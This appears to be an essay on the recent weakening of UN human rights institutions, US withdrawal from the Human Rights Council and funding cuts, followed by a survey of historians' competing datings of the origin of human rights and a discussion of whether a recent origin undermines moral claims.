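### The United States and the Human Rights Council

The Trump administration pulled the United States out of the UN Human Rights Council in 2025 and accused it of bias against America and Israel. That November, it sent nobody to the Universal Periodic Review of the US record. The Council gave it another year, but the US again did not attend on 10 November 2026. ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) describes this as the first time a country has completely avoided the review since the Council was created two decades ago. The Council cannot review a state that does not attend, so it postponed the matter until January 2027, as Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human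 rights review for second time* (2026) reports.

Even one absentee out of 193 member states matters, because the review depends entirely on governments turning up. It is also the part of the UN system for which there is unusually good evidence of an effect. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that if the predominant power stays away, "then you are in big trouble". Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls on other states to make sure there are consequences. Without them, a government with more to hide will find it easier to stay away next time.

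Besides turning against the review, the administration has closed the country's foreign aid agency. According to Logos, it has also been shutting down the State Department's human rights bureau and has imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and four judges of the International Criminal Court.

Hopgood was right that the institutions depend heavily on the United States. But he expected American support to fade because American power did, and it isn't clear that this is what happened. The United States still has the world's largest economy and is the UN's largest contributor, and its government chose to withdraw. A different government could reverse this, as the Biden administration reversed the first Trump administration's 2018 withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council. Hopgood might reply that voters who felt more secure about their country's position would not have elected such a government.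 That is possible, but it is a looser argument than the one he made in 2014.

### Less money for monitoring

The UN's human rights office, headed by Volker Türk, investigates abuses and supports the Council and the treaty committees. Its money comes partly from the UN's regular budget, which states must fund, and partly from voluntary contributions. The figures in the table come from Global Issues' *UN Human Rights Office Launches USD 400 million Appeal* (2026).

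| Human rights office, millions of US dollars | Approved or requested for 2025 | Received in 2025 | Approved or requested for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 246 | 191.5 | 224.3 |
| Voluntary contributions | 500 | 257.8 | 400 |
| Total | 746 | 449.3 | 624.3 |

The office therefore received about 60 per cent of what it had planned for. An appeal for voluntary money partly reflects what the office hopes to receive, so the shortfall in the regular budget is the better sign of trouble. Swissinfo's *Budget cuts hit the underfunded UN Human Rights Office* (2026) reports that the office carried out 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 the year before. It lost 300 of its 2,000 posts, reduced or ended its presence in 17 countries and cut its programme on Myanmar, which is in a civil war, by 60 per cent.

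The treaty committees have lost even more capacity, having had to give up about 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025 and about 40 per cent in 2026. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), the 2026 cancellations postponed 51 reviews of states, as well as decisions on more than 100 complaints from individuals. Clearing the backlog of state reports would now take almost four years, up from two in 2023. A state could go as long as 14 years between reviews, which are supposed to take place every four or five years.

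Much of this comes from a shortage of cash across the whole UN. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) reports an American debt of nearly 4 billion dollars, of which the United States paid about 160 million in February 2026. China pays in full but months late, and by mid-July only 120 of the 193 member states had paid their dues for the year. Peacekeeping and humanitarian aid have suffered too, so the shortage is not evidence that governments have turned against human rights in particular.

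But some governments do seem to have singled out human rights. Swissinfo describes an investigation by ISHR into the UN's advisory committee on budgets, which meets in private. ISHR found that the committee regularly recommends deeper cuts to human rights than to other work. China lobbies for these cuts inside the committee. Russia then blocks agreement among the member states on the budget, so they fall back on the committee's figures. ISHR has a stake in this because it campaigns for more human rights funding, but the tactics it describes match what Hopgood expected of rising powers that value the UN but dislike its human rights work.

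There is much less evidence about campaign groups. In December 2025 Türk told reporters that funding for human rights organisations had been slashed around the world, "including at the grassroots level" (DVB, *UN human rights office in 'survival mode' amid major funding cuts*). At the same press conference, he said that movements opposed to human rights were increasingly well funded (Türk 2025, *OHCHR Volker Turk Press conference*). He gave no total for either. If he is right about the grassroots groups, that is a problem for Hopgood's view that local struggles can do without the global institution, because some of these groups evidently relied on the same donors as the institution.

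### What has become weaker

Recent evidence strongly supports two of the four kinds of decline. Human rights institutions have become weaker, and powerful states support them less. It is harder to show that governments respect rights less than they did in 2013, or that people have stopped using the language of human rights.

Even the institutional decline is uneven. The Human Rights Council adopted 34 resolutions at its autumn session in 2026 and, according to CIVICUS's *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026), renewed its scrutiny of Afghanistan, Burundi, Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. But two investigations it approved in 2025, into abuses in Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had not begun work by the end of that year because they lacked money. The Congo inquiry now has at most 60 per cent of the staff it needs. The Council keeps voting for investigations that its members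 will not fund, which is fairly close to Hopgood's picture of an institution that survives after it has stopped being effective.

Six days after that autumn session ended, the General Assembly elected Burundi to another term on the Council. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, places Burundi in its worst category for civic freedom. Each region had as many candidates as seats, so no seat was contested. This lack of competition is embarrassing for the Council but is weak evidence of a recent decline, because only the first election, in 2006, offered a choice in every region. CIVICUS also judges the incoming members slightly better on balance than those they replace, partly because China and Cuba had reached the limit of two consecutive terms.

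The language of human rights has declined less than the budgets. When the State Department explained why the United States would not attend its review, it accused the Council of making "a mockery of human rights" and of failing to condemn the worst violators, but did not reject human rights as foreign or outdated. Neier thinks that criticising governments in public still works, because most of them find it useful for trade, tourism and prestige to claim that they respect rights. The American statement fits that view and Hopgood's 2014 forecast that the language would remain visible, but it fits less well with his later suggestion that governments no longer need to bother with it.

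Neier's assessment of conduct is mixed. He agrees that rulers such as Putin, Xi, Modi and Trump have set the cause back, and he names Sudan, Myanmar and Ukraine among the places where people are now committing crimes against humanity. But he also counts large gains over the past three decades for women, disabled people and sexual minorities. He notes, too, that observers now judge armies by the laws of war, which they hardly did during the Vietnam War. Combining these into a single trend requires deciding how much weight to give a massacre relative to a change in marriage law.

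Nicholas Bequelin, whose essay started the exchange in The Ideas Letter, distinguishes human rights diplomacy from the moral movement for human rights. He thinks the diplomacy has always depended on powerful states and will wither if they withdraw their support, but he does not think this is true of the movement. That seems a reasonable way to read the events of 2025 and 2026, since the United States' refusal to pay its dues is not evidence that fewer people, there or elsewhere, think torture is wrong.

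The number of parties to the treaties has stayed high, but the decline makes that number less informative. When a committee examines a state every four or five years, remaining a party places at least a small burden on a government that ignores the treaty. If the committee examines the state only every 14 years, that burden almost disappears, and remaining a party is even weaker evidence that the government accepts the norms.

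## Did human rights become a mass moral language only in the 1970s?

In *The Last Utopia* (2010), the leading work of what historians call the revisionist history of human rights, Samuel Moyn argues that hardly anybody outside the UN cared about human rights until the 1970s, when they won a mass following within a few years. He rejects the familiar account of a rise over centuries, in which Greek and Christian thinkers recognised a common humanity, French revolutionaries declared its rights, and the United Nations completed the work in 1948. Hopgood thought that human rights reached their peak between 1991 and 2011.

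Moyn compares earlier historians of human rights to church historians, who used to treat Judaism as an early form of Christianity that had not yet understood itself. He complains that human rights historians have searched the past for anything resembling human rights and described it as a step towards them. If he is right, people who say the norms in human rights instruments are long-standing cannot rely on a vote by diplomats in 1948, because it doesn't show that many other people held those norms then.

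### Rights inside the state and rights above it

Moyn begins with the French Revolution. The deputies who declared the "rights of man and citizen" in 1789 were founding a new political order, and the rights were for its citizens. In *Human Rights in History*, an essay published in The Nation the same year as his book, he writes that for most of modern history, too, people who invoked rights usually wanted a nation-state of their own or a better position in the one they had. Human rights in the present sense are standards above the state, which foreigners can use to criticise how a government treats its own people. Moyn considers this a different concept from the rights of man, although French speakers call both *droits de l'homme*.

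The distinction helps explain how slaveholders could write about unalienable rights. A review of the book in New Left Review points out that the American Declaration of Independence claimed self-government for a whole people, and individual rights only as part of founding a state.

But Moyn separates human rights too sharply from the earlier rights of man. Gary Bass, a political scientist who reviewed Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010) with some hostility in *The New Republic*, recalls that Jeremy Bentham appealed to the rights of man in 1793 when he told the French to free their colonies. Bass also notes that most human rights work today takes place within states. Human Rights Watch, for example, had just recommended that Nigeria limit its chief of police to a single five-year term. A Nigerian who campaigns for this is demanding something from her own government, as a French citizen did in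 1789, though she can also cite a treaty and get help from an organisation in New York.

### 1948 and the end of empire

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration without a vote against, but Moyn finds little sign that many people noticed. He calls the Declaration "a funeral wreath laid on the grave of wartime hopes" in *The Last Utopia*. In *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948*, Moyn (2014) allows that the drafting received some attention in Europe, but no movement for human rights followed. Voters in the industrial democracies were much more interested in the welfare states their own governments were promising, and most of the few who had heard of the Declaration probably read it as a template for such a state.

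Moyn also denies that the Declaration was a response to the Holocaust. In his essay for The Nation, he writes that nobody mentioned the genocide of the Jews during the weeks of debate in the General Assembly, although delegates often cited other Nazi crimes. Bass replies with the example of Hersch Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer who lost almost his entire family in the Holocaust, worked for the prosecution at Nuremberg and published *International Law and Human Rights* in 1950. But Lauterpacht's motives cannot show why governments voted as they did. Lauterpacht also gives Moyn some support, because he denounced the Declaration in 1948 as a defeat for the ideals it proclaimed.

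People under colonial rule had a further reason to ignore the Declaration. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, the Allies had promised peoples self-determination. Churchill later said this applied only to Hitler's empire, and the Declaration left self-determination out. On Moyn's account, the colonies wanted independence and the Allies offered them human rights as a consolation prize. Anticolonial leaders therefore sought states of their own. When the new states gained a majority in the General Assembly, they made self-determination the first human right, which in Moyn's view changed what the term meant.

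This part of the argument has the most evidence against it. Bass lists 18 African countries whose constitutions referred to the Universal Declaration after independence, and he notes that Nelson Mandela cited it at his trial in 1964. In the Ciampi Institute's interview *Human rights history before and after 1989*, the historian Stefan-Ludwig Hoffmann says that self-determination and human rights always came first in the founding documents of anticolonial organisations such as the African National Congress.

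Moyn could answer that these leaders were using human rights to claim a state, or a vote in one, as people had earlier used the rights of man. That is often true. Mandela, for example, quoted the Declaration's statement that a government's authority comes from the will of the people. But he was also appealing to a UN text against his own country's law, which is close to what Moyn says people did only later.

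In a 2012 review for the Harvard International Law Journal, Caroline Anderson objects that Moyn never explains why only individual rights should count as human rights. Both 1966 Covenants begin with the right of peoples to self-determination. If group rights can be human rights, the large anticolonial movement was at least partly a human rights movement.

### Why the 1970s

Finally, Moyn argues that human rights replaced earlier ideals. The UN declared 1968 International Human Rights Year and held a conference in Tehran, which the Shah of Iran, a dictator, opened by crediting the ancient Persians with discovering human rights. That year, protesters in the streets of Paris and many other cities wanted a better kind of socialism, an end to Western domination of poorer countries, or a less materialistic society. According to Moyn, none of them imagined a world governed by human rights. Moses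 Moskowitz, who had run a non-governmental organisation at the UN for many years, complained afterwards that human rights had yet to interest intellectuals, reformers or moralists.

Over the next decade many people in the West lost faith in revolution. Communism had led to repression, several newly independent states had become dictatorships, and the Vietnam War had discredited American anti-communism. Human rights then seemed attractive because people could support them without sharing a wider political program. They could demand the release of a prisoner without first agreeing about capitalism. The same neutrality had made human rights uninteresting in the 1940s, when the urgent question was what kind of welfare state to build and human rights were no help in answering it. A strength of Moyn's theory is that it explains both the early failure and the later success by this neutrality.

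Some later research fits this explanation. *Beyond the Search for Origins* (Jiménez Botta, 2026), a review of recent work, describes Salar Mohandesi's study of French and American radicals who opposed the Vietnam War. They had supported the Vietnamese revolution, and began to use the language of human rights to publicise how South Vietnam treated its prisoners. After the communists won, some former supporters turned the same language against them. Mohandesi thinks the radicals had come to see the Vietnamese as victims to be rescued instead of people fighting for their own liberation.

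It is harder to show that disappointment caused the change. Bass asks why the other ideals should have expired in the mid-1970s rather than at another time. He prefers the political scientist Samuel Huntington's explanation of the wave of democratisation that began in Portugal in 1974. In Huntington's account, economic growth had produced urban middle classes who wanted more freedom, and the oil shocks then weakened the dictatorships. This account explains why dictatorships fell but not why people in Boston or Amsterdam wrote letters on behalf of foreign prisoners, so both explanations may be partly right. The older ideals also had not disappeared. In October 1981 millions of people in Western Europe demonstrated against nuclear weapons, many more than ever marched for Amnesty International.

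### The events of 1975 to 1978

Several events in a short time brought human rights to wide public attention. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies, the United States, Canada and nearly all the states of Western Europe recognised Europe's post-war borders and promised to respect human rights. The agreement was not a treaty, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague could now ask their governments to keep a promise they had signed and published.

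In his inaugural address on 20 January 1977, President Jimmy Carter said that the American commitment to human rights "must be absolute". Moyn says that most people had never heard of human rights before then. The speech started an argument in Washington and European capitals about what a foreign policy based on human rights would require. It also suited American politics after Vietnam and Watergate, because it could unite a divided Democratic Party.

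Amnesty International received the Nobel Peace Prize in December 1977. Moyn describes it as practically unknown in the 1960s. Its members, organised in local groups, wrote to governments on behalf of individual prisoners, which let ordinary people take part without going through the UN. In 1978, activists in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch.

Moyn measured the change in vocabulary by counting how often the phrase "human rights" appeared in the *New York Times* and the London *Times*. In an interview about the book, he describes the chart as a flat line at zero before the 1940s, a blip in that decade, and a massive spike in both papers in 1977. The *New York Times* printed the phrase nearly five times as often that year as in any earlier year. Use of the phrase never fell back to its earlier levels in either paper.

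A fivefold increase over the previous record is too large and sudden to come from thicker newspapers or a gradual change of style. Carter's speech must account for some of it, because reporters repeat what a president says about foreign policy. But use of the phrase "human rights" didn't fall back after he left office, which suggests it was not only his slogan.

The flat line before the 1940s is weaker evidence. English speakers used to say "the rights of man" or "natural rights", and a search for "human rights" misses both. Moyn acknowledges in his epilogue that speakers of French and German never adopted a new phrase, so a similar count in their newspapers could not detect a change in the concept. The English phrase is also older than the chart suggests. Thomas Jefferson used it in 1806 when he asked Congress to ban the slave trade, Woodrow Wilson used it in Iowa in 1919, and John F. Kennedy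 promised to defend human rights "at home and around the world" in his inaugural address in 1961. Moyn is wrong that no president before Carter except Franklin Roosevelt had really mentioned the concept, but he is right about how rarely people read or heard the phrase.

The counts also come from just two newspapers, both in rich countries. Moyn told Columbia Magazine that his claim concerned "common speech in English". In the epilogue he adds that a global human rights revolution, if there was one, has happened only since the 1980s, as governments and local groups around the world learned the language. He has good evidence only that public vocabulary changed suddenly in Britain and the United States.

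### The case for the eighteenth century

Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution, dates human rights to the decades before it. *Human Rights and History* (Hoffmann, 2016) summarises the argument of her book *Inventing Human Rights* (2007). She argues that readers of novels written as letters learned to imagine the feelings of people unlike themselves, such as a servant girl, which may have made it harder for them to watch an execution or read about a man broken on the wheel. Campaigners against judicial torture won support from the 1760s onwards, and the revolutionaries then turned the new sympathy into law. Hunt thinks that once rights were declared self-evident, they were hard to withdraw and easy to extend. In France, Protestants gained equal political rights in 1789 and Jews full citizenship in 1791. In 1794 the revolutionaries abolished slavery in the colonies, though Napoleon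 later restored it.

Hunt's account explains why the appeals of 1977 worked so quickly, which Moyn's does not. People who read about a tortured prisoner in Chile did not need anyone to explain why torture was wrong. But her suggestion that reading novels changed people's brains is difficult to test, because nobody can examine the brains of eighteenth-century readers. Hunt also acknowledges that the revolutionaries claimed rights and killed their opponents in the same years.

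Moyn would say that the French reformers were improving their own state. One objection, published on The Immanent Frame, a website on religion and public life, is that Moyn treats almost any change in a concept as the birth of a new one. Democracy also meant something different in ancient Athens, where women and slaves could not vote, yet few people would say the idea began when they gained the vote.

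### The courts that freed slaves

The American law professor Jenny Martinez has a better reply to Moyn, because her case comes closer to his own definition. In *Human Rights and History*, Martinez (2013) defends her book on the slave trade and international law. Britain banned its subjects from the trade in 1807, and its activists then wanted other countries to stop. In 1814 about 750,000 of Britain's roughly 12 million people, or one in sixteen, signed petitions for a stronger clause against the slave trade in the peace treaty with France.

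The British government used bribes, threats and moral argument to get other states to sign treaties against the slave trade, and it set up international courts to enforce them. Naval patrols could bring captured slave ships before these courts, which could free the people on board. Martinez argues that this was the first time states had used a network of treaties and courts to protect people who were not their nationals, on the ground that nobody should be treated this way.

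The courts freed about 80,000 people. In 1835, the peak year, these courts and British courts acting alone together dealt with 39 per cent of known slave voyages. That total was still a small part of the transatlantic trade, and many of those freed ended up in conditions little better than slavery. Martinez does not claim that the courts ended the trade, but she points out that the International Criminal Court had convicted one person in its first ten years.

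British motives were also mixed. British planters in the West Indies could no longer import slaves and did not want French planters to have that advantage. John Quincy Adams, then an American diplomat, suspected that Britain mainly wanted a right to search other countries' ships in peacetime. Moyn makes a similar complaint about Martinez's book, but mixed motives do not distinguish the nineteenth century from the twentieth, since Carter's human rights policy also served American interests against the Soviet Union.

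A stronger reply is that the courts judged ships at sea, not governments. Slavery remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888. The treaties also covered only one abuse, whereas Amnesty and the UN committees work from a general list of rights.

The activists' vocabulary was different too. Philip Alston, who reviewed Martinez's book, searched a 400-page collection of abolitionist pamphlets from the 1780s and 1790s and found "rights" 28 times but never "human rights". Martinez answers that too many abolitionist sources mention rights for her to have reviewed them all, and that historians have long established that such ideas influenced the movement. She is probably right about the ideas, but Alston's count suggests that a mass movement and international courts emerged about a century and a half before the phrase "human rights" became common.

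### Latin America in the 1940s, Jamaica in the 1960s

Kathryn Sikkink, who defended the movement's record against Hopgood, gives Latin American governments much of the credit for the human rights advances of the 1940s. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the UN, Panama proposed including a bill of rights in the organisation's charter. In the spring of 1948, the states of the Americas met in Bogotá and adopted the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, about seven months before the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This evidence weakens the idea that a few Western powers created human rights for everyone else.

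Sikkink's evidence does less to undermine Moyn's choice of the 1970s, because it is mostly about governments. Moyn accepts that small states and private groups campaigned in San Francisco, but thinks they won only a symbolic mention of human rights in the UN Charter while the great powers kept control of the Security Council. Neither the Universal Declaration nor the American Declaration adopted at Bogotá was binding at first, and governments could support both without any popular movement behind them.

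The Danish historian Steven Jensen places the breakthrough in the 1960s. In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), which Hoffmann cites, he shows that Jamaica and Liberia did most to make race and religion central to the UN's human rights work in that decade. Jamaica became independent in 1962 and soon proposed the International Human Rights Year that ended in the Tehran conference. The General Assembly adopted the convention on racial discrimination and the two Covenants only after many former colonies had joined the UN.

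Moyn largely concedes this. He told Columbia Magazine that without the new states there would have been no Covenants. He objects that these states applied human rights to colonial rule and to Israel but rarely to themselves. This is a fair criticism of many of those governments, though the Western powers that supported apartheid South Africa were no more consistent. The mid-1960s are a better starting date for binding law than 1948 or 1977, since most of what the UN committees now enforce rests on treaties that states began to adopt then.

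### Was even 1977 too early?

Hoffmann dates the triumph of human rights later than Moyn does, to the 1990s. He argues that individual human rights became a basic concept of world politics only then, one that people fight over, cannot do without, and act upon with serious consequences. In the 1970s and 1980s, the phrase still competed with others such as "solidarity". The campaign against apartheid, for instance, drew on socialism and anticolonialism as well as on individual rights.

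Amnesty was also smaller than its fame suggests. Hoffmann notes that it had a substantial organisation only in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and West Germany, and that most members were content just to pay their dues. Professional researchers, lawyers and journalists ran Human Rights Watch with money from rich donors. The mass movements of the time were the peace, environmental and women's movements.

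Hoffmann also does not think that human rights activists brought down communism. The Polish movement Solidarity was a trade union with demands about work and citizenship. Students in Tiananmen Square asked for democracy and for the rights in China's own constitution. In Eastern Europe, people looked to a sovereign nation to guarantee their rights, much as people had in the nineteenth century. Western writers then used human rights to interpret what had happened. Hoffmann concludes that enthusiasm for human rights was a consequence of the upheavals around 1989.

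Hoffmann's best evidence is a comparison of two wars. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the American-led coalition justified its response by the violation of a member state's sovereignty, not by Saddam Hussein's killing of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons two years earlier. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN's approval, and justified this by the need to protect human rights. In his account, no government had justified a military intervention in this way between 1945 and the early 1990s. When Tanzania, Vietnam and India intervened against murderous neighbouring regimes in the 1970s, they acted for reasons of state.

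Hoffmann has shown that governments began treating human rights as a reason to override sovereignty only in the 1990s. But people can share a moral language for years before any government goes to war over it. Moyn (2016), in *End of Human Rights History*, replies that there is strong continuity between the 1970s and the 1990s, which seems right for the main organisations and much of the vocabulary.

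### What each historian is dating

These historians often agree about the events and disagree about which of them to call the beginning of human rights.

| Historian | Period | What the evidence mainly dates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 1760s to 1790s | The concept, and sympathy with strangers | Rules above the state |
| Martinez | Nineteenth century | International law and a movement | A general list of rights |
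| Sikkink | 1940s | Commitments by governments | Binding force, popular support |
| Jensen | 1960s | Binding worldwide treaties | Popular support in the West |
| Moyn | 1970s | A popular vocabulary and movement | Evidence from outside the West |
| Hoffmann | 1990s | Human rights as a reason for war | An explanation of the earlier spread |

Alston made the same point in his review of Martinez, observing that each author's choice of criteria largely determines the starting date. Moyn defines human rights as global norms that provide "the creed of a transnational social movement". By this definition, human rights cannot have begun with the Universal Declaration, whatever it contains, because no such movement existed in 1948. Alston adds that a movement on the scale Moyn requires could not have emerged until the 1970s.

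Anderson finds that Moyn applies his criteria unevenly. He discounts the European human rights system of the 1950s partly because it covered only one region, but he counts the prominence of that system's court in the 1980s as a great stride. She argues that if the test is a strong worldwide institution, the 1970s fail it too, and the founding of the International Criminal Court in the 1990s would be a better date. Moyn can partly defend his position because his main test is whether many people cared about human rights, and more did in the 1980s. But then he should not discount the early institutions for being weak.

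Even for a single abuse, historians can arrive at very different starting dates depending on what they count. During the Algerian War, which ended in 1962, left-wing French Catholics campaigned against their army's use of torture. According to a study by Rachel Johnston-White that Jiménez Botta reviews, they appealed to Christian conscience and explicitly refused to invoke the Universal Declaration. Their campaign belongs in a history of opposition to torture, but a historian counting uses of the phrase "human rights" would miss it.

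Agreeing on a definition would not settle the whole dispute. Martinez holds that later activists inherited something from the abolitionists. Campaigners for women's votes had often learned to organise in the anti-slavery movement, and she traces some organisations continuously from the abolitionist period to the later one. Moyn thinks that earlier history did little to prepare for the 1970s. He acknowledges that some activists of that decade had worked for civil rights or against the Vietnam War, but he sees those movements as separate and already past their peak. Historians can investigate this disagreement by tracing people, money and methods from one campaign to the next. The abolitionists' petitions and public meetings resemble later campaigns enough to make Moyn's "seemingly from nowhere" an exaggeration.

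### After the search for one origin

Hunt, Moyn and Hoffmann contributed to a 2016 forum in the journal *Past & Present*. Hoffmann tried to reconcile the other two, agreeing with Moyn that international human rights politics was new and with Hunt that it had a deeper history. He also wanted historians to study the nineteenth century more closely. Moyn praised the attempt, but warned that historians who include every cause must still decide which mattered most. He also suggested that Hoffmann had made the last interesting move available in the debate.

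That prediction was wrong. Historians have since published a great deal, including the multi-volume *Cambridge History of Rights*, which begins with the ancient world. Dan Edelstein and Jennifer Pitts edited the fourth volume, on the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Moyn edited the fifth with Meredith Terretta. Some recent scholars disagree with Moyn. In *Social Rights and the Politics of Obligation in History* (2022), a collection edited by Jensen and Charles Walton, Alston denies Moyn's claim that the social rights in the Universal Declaration came out of the Western welfare state. Barbara Keys traces the priority of civil and political rights over social ones to the collapse of the Eastern bloc between 1989 and 1992, closer to Hoffmann's date than to Moyn's.

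Other chapters in these collections describe uses of rights that do not fit Moyn's division between citizens' rights before the 1970s and universal rights afterwards. Cemil Aydin writes about African, Asian and Muslim reformers who asked European empires to recognise their rights in the name of civilisation and did not at first seek independent states. Terretta studies people in Togo and Tanganyika, then under international supervision, who invoked rights to try to recover land German colonisers had taken. Anne-Isabelle Richard and Stella Krepp show that much human rights work during the Cold War took place between the national and global levels, through regional agreements such as the American Convention of 1969 and the African Charter of 1981.

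In a February 2026 review article, Jiménez Botta reports that historians have given up the idea of a single origin, and that historians of the late twentieth century have moved beyond Moyn's strict division. Historians still argue about origins, especially before the French and Haitian revolutions. Jiménez Botta credits the revisionists with ending the story that human rights had risen steadily since antiquity, but describes the field as fragmented, with no consensus between the recent collections or even within them. Moyn himself has shifted his emphasis. In *When Splitters become Lumpers*, the law professor Rosenblum complains that *Not Enough*, Moyn's 2018 book on inequality, relies on the kind of historical continuity that Moyn had attacked in *The Last Utopia*.

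The instruments also contain norms of different ages. International law permitted the slave trade in 1800 and prohibited it by 1900. Self-determination was missing from the Universal Declaration, and the General Assembly recognised it as a right of all peoples in 1960. Many people now consider the prevention of genocide the most obvious human rights cause. It had its own treaty in 1948, but Moyn finds that activists made it a priority of the human rights movement only by the mid-1990s.

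## What a recent origin shows about a moral claim

Moyn argues that human rights became a common moral language only in the 1970s. Some people conclude from this merely that there was not always agreement about human rights. Others infer that human rights are a local or passing fashion, or even that belief in them is a mistake. If Moyn is right, the historical evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the others.

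### Age as a source of authority

A recent origin matters most to people who defend human rights by appealing to their long history. Golder (2015), in *The Human Rights ‘History Wars’*, compares them to common lawyers, who may defend a practice by saying that people have followed it since time immemorial. That defence fails if somebody shows that the practice began within living memory. Golder thinks histories like Moyn's can damage the legitimacy of human rights in the same way, but only where someone has based that legitimacy on long acceptance.

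The recent origin of human rights therefore undermines the claim that people have always agreed on them. The date can also matter in law, since customary rules depend on long practice. *Human Rights Histories* (2015), a critical review of Moyn's book, argues that the dispute over their origin bears on what rights mean in law and on their political legitimacy.

Agreement on human rights may be recent, but it does not follow that people used to think torture was acceptable. The French Catholics who condemned it in Algeria did so without mentioning human rights. In The Immanent Frame's *On the recognition of human rights* (2015), the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff separates two histories. People have recognised particular rights that we would now call human rights since at least the twelfth century, when church lawyers discussed the rights of the poor and of foreigners. They began to treat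 such rights as a special class belonging to all human beings only later. Moyn himself told Inside Higher Ed that a great many ideologies, especially religious ones, have regarded humanity as a single moral community, and that human rights are just one version of this.

Alston's 2013 review of Martinez's book is titled "Does the Past Matter?" In a passage that Martinez quotes in her reply, he describes a struggle for the soul of the human rights movement, waged largely "through the proxy of genealogy". He sees a powerful case for continuity in how talk of rights evolved, but he also calls human rights "polycentric", meaning that they have several origins. If they do, no single date can do much to strengthen or weaken the authority of human rights as a whole.

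Golder points out that this also affects conservatives who want to return to a short list of early rights. They assume that human rights once had a true and original meaning, and he thinks historians have given them no reason to believe it.

### Whether human rights are local or temporary

The recent origin of human rights does not show that they are temporary unless one can also show that people took them up because of conditions that have since gone, and that nothing else now sustains them. A review of Moyn's book in La Vie des idées describes human rights as a newborn that other utopias will probably sweep away tomorrow. But compulsory schooling and votes for women are also fairly recent, and few people expect either to disappear soon.

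Moyn's history supports the first part. He argues that human rights succeeded because other ideals had collapsed, and he writes in the epilogue to *The Last Utopia* that the conditions for this were "fleeting" and are long gone. In *The Future of Human Rights*, Moyn (2014) adds that human rights rose between the two-bloc world of the Cold War and a coming world of several rival powers, where moral appeals will count for less. Martinez quotes a 2012 article in which Moyn predicted that other ideologies would replace human rights "rapidly and easily". She replies that even the "church historians" he mocks do not claim to predict the future like that.

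The second part has less support, and some of the evidence against it comes from Moyn's own epilogue. The activists of the 1970s mostly defended dissidents in Eastern Europe and victims of Latin American dictatorships. In the 1980s, others began using human rights to help new democracies deal with the crimes of the regimes they had replaced. The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'Baye coined the phrase "right to development" in 1972, and it entered the African Charter in 1981. People can use human rights for these purposes without ever having been disappointed by the failed revolutions of the 1960s. The causes Moyn identifies may therefore explain why human rights took off and still be weak evidence of how long they will last. The recent budget cuts and the American withdrawal from the Human Rights Council are better evidence.

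The charge that human rights are parochial also depends on why people outside the West adopted the language. It would be fairly convincing if they did so mainly to please Western audiences. Moyn reports that scholars disagree about whether they did. He mentions Latin American leftists who toned down their criticism of capitalism when seeking allies abroad, which is some evidence for the charge. But the disabled activists in China whom LuHan Gabel describes evidently found the disability convention useful without a foreign audience.

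### From "recent" to "mistaken"

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was poor evidence for the ring, but chemists later confirmed the structure by other means. "People began talking about human rights in the 1970s, so nobody really has any" is an example of the fallacy, because people may have had good reasons for believing in human rights, or found some later.

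Origins do sometimes matter, though. Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine because she read it on the station's departure board. She then learns that the board is broken and has displayed the same time for a month. The train may still leave at nine, but she no longer has a reason to think so. An argument that undermines a belief in this way is called a debunking argument, and it has roughly this form:

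1. People hold a belief because of a certain cause.
2. That cause would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. They have no other good reason for the belief.
4. They are therefore not justified in holding it.

The conclusion is that people should suspend judgement about the belief, which is weaker than saying that it is false. The second and third steps distinguish this argument from the genetic fallacy. In the best-known versions in moral philosophy, the premise is that natural selection favoured certain moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, and would have favoured them even if they were false.

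A critic could try the same argument with the politics of the 1970s. Appealing to human rights helped Carter unite a divided Democratic Party, and it would have helped just as much if nobody had any such rights. If people believed in human rights only for reasons like this, they should worry about whether the belief is true. But party tactics explain why the phrase filled the newspapers better than they explain why readers thought it wrong to torture prisoners. And the main cause in Moyn's account, disappointment with revolution, is relevant to whether the belief is true. Many people gave up on communism after learning how communist governments treated their prisoners. That treatment is a reason to think individuals need protection from the state, so at least some of these people had learned from experience.

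This reply assumes that the suffering of prisoners matters morally, and a sceptic about all morality would reject that assumption. Nobody can test a moral belief without relying on other moral beliefs, whereas the traveller can check his belief by walking to the platform. This is a real difficulty, but it isn't specific to the 1970s, because the sceptic would have to doubt the oldest moral beliefs as well.

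### The condemnation of slavery

The condemnation of slavery is also recent by historical standards. People kept slaves for thousands of years, and Martinez notes that international law even encouraged the slave trade at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Few people today think slavery is any less wrong because most societies took so long to condemn it. If moral beliefs gained authority with age, a defender of slavery in 1780 would have had a better case than an abolitionist.

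People did not always agree that slavery was wrong, but calling the earlier view a consensus leaves out enslaved people, who rebelled aboard slave ships and, in 1791, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. These rebellions show that the people with the most at stake had not accepted their own enslavement, though they do not prove that every rebel objected to slavery as an institution.

The abolitionists might also have failed. In his review of Moyn's book, Bass cites the writer Adam Hochschild, who sees nothing inevitable about their victory. Had they lost, many more people would have gone on thinking slavery acceptable, and those people would have been wrong. The moral claims also don't depend on whether the abolitionists' campaign inspired later activists. In The Nation's *Of Deserts and Promised Lands*, Moyn argues that Martinez would not have had to rediscover the slave-trade courts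 if they had left a lasting legacy. That may be a good objection to her history, but it does not weaken the case against slavery or torture.

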